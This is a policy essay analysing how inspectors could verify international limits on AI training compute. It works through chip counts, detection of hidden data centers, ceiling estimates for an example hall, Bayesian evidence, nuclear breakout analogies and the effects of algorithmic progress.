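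These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The figures come from Epoch AI, which puts the computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The shares also match those in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which lists Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and Chinese companies with just over 5%. Anyone searching for the missing million could therefore be looking for a million H100s or for only about 113,000 Rubins, which would provide the same FP8 compute and fit in fewer than 1,600 racks.

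A million H100-equivalents is a weak limit for a single inspection. It equals more than twelve of the example halls and could perform up to 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at FP8, fifteen times the largest training run that any of the treaty proposals would allow.

The estimate is also very uncertain, because it is a small difference between large numbers. A 5% error in total sales would double the estimate or reduce it to zero. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of its 90% intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. These intervals cover parts of the market, though, and some of the errors should cancel out in the total. The database omits smaller chip makers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired.

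Much of the untraced stock probably has ordinary owners. Epoch AI's "Other" category includes cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses that run their own models, and national laboratories. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the category, but it has confident estimates for some members, such as Tesla. Smuggled chips may be a large part of the rest, since Epoch AI's median estimate of them is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

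Chips not yet switched on also make missing chips harder to account for. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running about three months after its sale, so only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. The difference is almost as large as the whole untraced stock. A state could truthfully say that some of its missing chips were in warehouses or on their way to a data center, and inspectors would have to check that claim.

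At Li's estimated growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, total sales would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If 5% were again unaccounted for, that would be 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

National totals are no more certain. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, while by Epoch AI's other count, Chinese companies owned about 5% at the end of 2025. The 10% figure is based on customs and production data and counts chips by location, while the 5% figure counts them by buyer and leaves out smuggled chips. Location is the more useful measure for assessing the balance between two countries that have signed a treaty.

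### Finding unknown data centers

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI database that had located 15% of the world's AI compute. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI finds sites through news, permits and satellite images, and looks for outdoor cooling equipment together with rows of backup generators and a substation. It warns that it probably misses many data centers under 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

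Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 MW, the power that 10,000 H100s need, and that detection gets much harder below that. The main reason is cooling:

| Size | Power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
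| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Similar to the air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings |

The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes from a single image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the result doesn't establish the size of the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers.

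The 10 MW figure is also a measure of heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. In Nvidia's most efficient Rubin configuration, 10 MW supports about 35,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. As chips improve, inspectors therefore have to find smaller and smaller sites to rule out hidden ones above a given computing speed.

Electricity records could help if the power companies cooperate. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers use a large and nearly constant amount of power, but so do some factories, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, few enough that investigators could check them one by one. For sites above 0.1 MW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000.

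All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide. In FP8 at 40% utilization, a cluster in that range could complete a training run of 6 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The upper figure exceeds the example hall's 4.9 × 10^26, so inspectors could inventory every chip in the hall correctly and still miss a larger facility elsewhere.

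People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Whistleblower programs need no new technology and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A small data center has fewer employees who could report it.

Secret data centers are so hard to find that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search. Few companies would need monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip to a monitored facility, they would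 have to search only for chips sold before the tracking began. At the recent growth rate, those older chips would make up less than 40% of the world's AI compute after one year and about 15% after two. A treaty that capped chip production would slow this decline.

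## A full estimate and what it can rule out

Suppose that inspectors last visited the example facility 90 days ago. They return to find out whether the hall could have completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP since then, the size that Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would ban. The operator won't show them its logs. After three days on site, they have these notes:

- They scanned 2,000 H100 servers and 1,800 Rubin trays, which matches the declared 16,000 H100s and 7,200 Rubins. They allow for having missed one Rubin rack and 100 H100 servers.
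- They timed one chip in each of 59 randomly chosen H100 servers and 59 randomly chosen Rubin trays. Every chip passed.
- Delivery notes and meter records disagree about when the Rubins started running. It was between 75 and 90 days ago.
- The substation can deliver 69 MW, and the inspectors can account for 59 MW.

### The inputs and their ranges

The table's last column shows how much larger the result is at the high end of each range than at the low end. Every row except the number format row assumes each chip's fastest training format.

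| Input | Low end | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | As declared | One more Rubin rack, 100 more H100 servers | 1.01 |
| Share of "H100s" that are really Rubins | 0% | 5% | 1.09 |
| Days the Rubins ran | 75 | 90 | 1.17 |
| Power for hidden chips | 0 MW | 10 MW | 1.5 |
| Utilization | 13% (Beam, after all losses) | 43% (Llama 3.1 at its best) | 3.3 |
| Number format | BF16 | NVFP4 on Rubins, FP8 on H100s | 6.4 |

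The estimate of the hall's compute over the 90 days ranges from 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, with every input at its low end, to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, with every input at its high end, which is 38 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the number format accounts for half of this spread and utilization for a third. The count and the labels, which took most of the inspectors' time, account for about 3%.

These errors are small because the inspectors counted the hardware directly. If they had relied on the cooling equipment alone, they could only have narrowed the number of Rubin racks to between 46 and 176. A second recount would be a waste of time. A single reliable document showing which number format the operator used for training would improve the estimate more than another week of inspection.

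### Likely values and guarantees

The two extremes are poor guesses at what an ordinary operator did. If each input had a 1 in 20 chance of being at its high end or beyond, and the inputs were independent, all six would be that high in one case out of 64 million. Independent errors partly cancel, so a standard way to combine them is to add the squares of their logarithms:

error factor = exp(½ × √((ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …))

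Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios in the last column of the table. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the error factor is 3.1. The middle of the full range is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the likely range is 8 × 10^25 to 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP. This range is rough because changing the number format changes a chip's speed in steps, and faster formats usually lower utilization.

If an operator is cheating, the inputs to the estimate aren't independent. An operator who wants to exceed the limit will use the fastest number format, run every chip every day, mislabel some chips and hide others. Inspectors therefore can't multiply together the small probabilities that each input is at its worst. To guarantee an upper limit on training compute, they have to assume the worst case for every input at once, including 100% utilization.

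The declared chips could then have performed 22 × 10^26 FLOP over the 90 days. The missed rack and servers add 0.3 × 10^26, Rubins mislabeled as H100s add 2 × 10^26 if they make up 5% of the chips with that label, and hidden chips drawing 10 MW add 11 × 10^26. The total is 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

This guarantee still depends on sampling, and 59 tests would miss a 5% fraud one time in 20. Without any tests, the inspectors would have to allow for the possibility that all 16,000 supposed H100s were Rubins, which would add 41 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^26.

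The inspectors report three numbers for the period:

- **Compute ceiling:** 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, with all allowances for hidden and mislabeled chips.
- **Plausible run size:** 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, for the declared chips in FP8 at 40% utilization.
- **Part of the ceiling resting on tested chips:** 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This is 95% of what the declared chips could do, because the tests show with 95% confidence for each model that at least 95% of the chips are what the operator says.

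The limit of 10^27 FLOP lies between the ceiling and the plausible run size. The declared chips would have needed 82% utilization in FP8 or 45% in NVFP4 to reach it in 90 days. Scher and colleagues assume 50% in FP8 when estimating the cost of training runs, which would give 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP here. A run above the limit would therefore have taken exceptional engineering, but the inspectors can't rule it out. They couldn't rule it out even if they proved that there is no hidden room, because the part of the ceiling based on tested chips is already twice the limit.

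### If the ceiling is below the limit

An inspection gives its clearest answer when the ceiling is below the limit. Suppose the inspectors had come before the Rubins arrived, when the hall had only its 16,000 H100s. The H100s' ceiling for 90 days is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a quarter of the limit. The argument that the operator complied has four premises:

1. The inventory includes every chip that ran at the site during the period.
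2. No chip can run faster than the rate the inspectors assigned to it.
3. No chip ran for longer than the period.
4. The agreement counts operations in the same way as the inspectors.

If all four are true, the site performed less than 10^27 FLOP, so no run of that size took place there in those 90 days. This follows regardless of the operator's honesty, skill or purpose.

The premises about the inventory and the chips' speed are the most likely to fail. If 5% of the H100s were really Rubins, the ceiling would rise to 4.5 × 10^26, still well below the limit. But if the inspectors also had 10 MW of unexplained power, they would have to raise the ceiling to 1.5 × 10^27, which is above the limit. They can rule out a training run over the limit in the H100 hall only if they get the unexplained power below about 5 MW. In this case, the outcome depends on tracing cables and sealing breakers rather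 than on testing more chips.

The conclusion also applies to only one site and one period, so it doesn't exclude a run that started before the previous visit or used chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes clearing a data center by showing either that it is incapable of a large run or that its chips were doing something else. Showing that one site is incapable is weaker evidence when training can be spread over several sites.

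A full estimate also cannot rule out imported models. The operator may have copied or finished a model that somebody else trained, without doing a large run itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of pretraining compute. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^27 FLOP to pretrain would therefore typically need less than 10^25 FLOP, which even the H100 hall could perform in nine days in FP8 at 40% utilization.

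Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The savings may be smaller for today's largest models, but no chip count can rule out distillation. Even if a low ceiling shows that the hall did not produce the forbidden amount of computation, the hall could still contain a forbidden model.

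### If the ceiling is above the limit

A ceiling above the limit is weak evidence of a violation, because it shows only that one was possible, and ordinary commercial sites have ceilings just as high. A site with GB200 racks running in 4-bit arithmetic needs about 12,900 B200 GPUs and 27 MW of IT power to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Each building at Abilene has almost four times that capacity. Nvidia has announced a Japanese data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs for "physical AI". At its peak rate, the data center could pass 10^27 FLOP in 12 days.

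Large runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Bayes' theorem shows how little a high ceiling should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst thinks before the inspection that there is a 2% chance that the operator did a forbidden run in the hall. If it did, the inspectors will find a ceiling above the limit with 95% probability, allowing for a 5% chance that they miss important hardware. If it didn't, they will still find one with 80% probability, because most large AI data centers have that capacity. After a high result, the probability of a violation is:

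(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.98) = 2.4%

The inspection has raised the analyst's estimated probability of a violation from 2% to 2.4%. A ceiling below the limit would have lowered it to 0.5%, so a low ceiling is much stronger evidence of innocence than a high ceiling is of guilt. The inputs are invented, but this result hardly depends on them as long as most innocent sites also have high ceilings.

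Other findings can change the probability far more. If the inspectors also found, say, a row of false labels, and that was 20 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, the probability would rise from 2.4% to about 33%.

This matters most to a state considering a military strike. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) mentions force as a possible last resort for enforcing limits on AI, comparable to the most extreme efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. At 2.4%, about 41 of every 42 strikes would hit a data center that had done nothing forbidden.

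A strike after a training run might also come too late, because it would destroy the chips but could leave the model intact on a disk somewhere else. Barnett says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and considers verifying that a developer has deleted every copy an unsolved problem. Before a run, a state has less drastic options, such as demanding that the operator switch off the chips and let inspectors confirm it.

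Two states can also read the same inspection report and disagree. An analyst who started at 30% instead of 2% would move to 34% after the high ceiling, so the gap between the two analysts would be as wide as before. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar disagreement between US and Israeli assessments of the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program, apparently caused by differences in doctrine, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

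### Comparison with uranium enrichment

The calculation for the hall closely resembles estimates of a country's nuclear "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. Centrifuges enrich uranium by increasing its share of the isotope U-235, and analysts measure their output in separative work units (SWU). The time needed is:

days = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per day)

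After the June 2025 strikes, Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programs, applied this method to a hypothetical secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges. It assumed 4 SWU a year for each of 2,436 machines and 6.6 for each of the other 696, for a total of 39.3 SWU a day. The table shows the minimum time to make fuel for five weapons.

| Starting material | Work needed (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|
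| Natural uranium | 19,464 | 496 days |
| Uranium enriched to 5% | 5,987 | 153 days |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 561 | 15 days |

Starting with enriched uranium is like starting AI training with an imported model, because most of the enrichment or training is already done. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* says that output is generally proportional to the number of centrifuges and their SWU rating, but that the starting material can speed up the process considerably.

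Nuclear analysts also distinguish what machines could do in theory from what they could do in practice. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, Albright and Burkhard (2020) warn against calculations that assume ideally arranged centrifuges, because these make Iran's breakout seem much faster than it could be. They correct for this with computer simulations and data on how Iran's centrifuges have performed. They call the result a credible worst case, which allows for breakage and inefficiency but not for every delay Iran might face. Of the three numbers for the hall, the plausible run size is closest to this worst case, while the ceiling resembles the ideal calculation they reject.

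They reject it because they want a realistic minimum time, whereas the inspectors use the ceiling to rule out larger training runs. A government deciding how urgently to respond should use the plausible run size.

For February 2020, Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The range for the hall is much wider, partly because nuclear analysts could estimate output from years of operating data. But Albright and Burkhard's results can also depend heavily on one assumption. For January 2016, when the nuclear deal with Iran took effect, they calculated 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only its older centrifuges, and seven to eight months if it also reinstalled 1,000 more advanced ones from storage. Like the choice of number format, this assumption is about what the operator would do with equipment whose quantity is known.

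The biggest difference is that enrichment produces uranium that inspectors can weigh and compare with the amount that went in, while computation uses up electricity and leaves no stock to weigh. Before the strikes, Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran Watch calculates was enough for 12 weapons if enriched further. If centrifuges had secretly made more, inspectors could look for missing feed material or unexplained product.

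Nuclear material can go missing too. After the strikes, reports disagreed about where Iran's enriched uranium was, but the stockpile still had a known size and nobody could copy it.

Nuclear limits also have a firmer physical basis. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded" (quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*). Experts disagree about how much weapon-grade uranium a bomb needs. Albright and Burkhard use 25 kilograms, while Iran Watch mentions estimates as low as seven. These figures differ by a factor of less than four, while the treaty proposals' limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand.

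### From capacity to actual use

The inspectors could draw stronger conclusions if they could measure what the chips did. They might do this with power readings, because every operation takes energy. In a 2026 experiment, software recorded the power draw and other signals of two V100s, Nvidia data center chips from 2017, while they ran imitation training jobs of known size. After calibration on some of the jobs, it estimated the FLOP of the others with a median error of 10.4%. The median error rose to about 25% for jobs designed to mislead it, and the worst estimate was 41% too low.

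An estimate with an error of that size would still be accurate enough for the hall. If inspectors estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP from power readings and that was 41% too low, the true figure would be 8.5 × 10^26, still below 10^27. They could then rule out 10^27 FLOP of training on the declared chips, which they can't do from a chip count alone.

But results from two old chips may not carry over to a hall with 23,200. The jobs ran on random data and used a single 16-bit number format. A Rubin is almost nine times as fast in NVFP4 as in BF16, so if it draws similar power in both, inspectors can learn little from an energy reading until they know the format. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors, through software that a real operator would control. And one person designed both the estimator and the attempts to fool it, which is a much easier test than facing a hostile state with months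 to prepare.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a second approach compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips run, and a data center that both sides trust repeats parts of the declared work to check that the results match. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip time is too short for a forbidden run. In the example hall, the inspectors would first have to reduce the amount of unexplained power, because hidden chips drawing 10 MW could exceed the limit alone. If they got it down to 2 MW, the operator would have to account for just over two thirds of the other chips' capacity.

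This approach needs no new chips, but it requires access to code, which states may guard as closely as military secrets. It also needs a data center that both rivals would trust with that code.

### Algorithmic progress

A more basic objection is that algorithms and training data keep improving, so an operator could stay below 10^27 FLOP and still train a model the limit was meant to prevent.

Barnett cites estimates of the speed that range from 3 to 60 times less compute per year for the same capability. The 60× figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given score on an index of capabilities, then averages the trends with subjective weights. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes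 10^27 FLOP to train today.

| Annual reduction | Compute needed after two years | Time in the example hall (FP8, 40% utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 20 days |
| 10-fold | 10^25 FLOP | 44 hours |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.2 hours |

The usual reply is that governments can lower the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the European Commission can change the EU's threshold without full parliamentary approval, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues allows changes after it takes effect. But a lower limit makes inspections less informative. At 10^25 FLOP, almost any AI data center has a ceiling above the limit, so a high ceiling is even weaker evidence than in the Bayesian example. Hidden sites also become more dangerous, because a smaller one is enough to exceed the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for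 hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement.

For this reason, Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes violations easier to hide. That could slow the decline, but enforcing it requires inspecting laboratories and interviewing researchers, and counting chips doesn't help with either. Barnett adds that such restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

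Small, hidden clusters may gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design and found that the modern models' advantage grows with training compute. According to Epoch AI's summary, the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a billionth of the compute used in the runs at issue here, and better data and distillation may help small developers as much as large ones.

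A more modest defense is to use FLOP only to decide which models and sites deserve a closer look. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone but considers it an easy initial filter, partly because outsiders who monitor data centers may be able to verify it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) agrees, but expects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a growing number of models will need review even with the filter.

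Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold could perform like one above it if its users let it compute for longer on each task. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times the usual computation. None of the rules compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) bases an obligation on computation after training.

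The inspectors' ceiling covers all the arithmetic the chips can do, whether they are training a model or running one, so it does not have this gap. An agreement that limited a site's computing speed, and not just the size of its training runs, would therefore restrict both uses with the same chip count.
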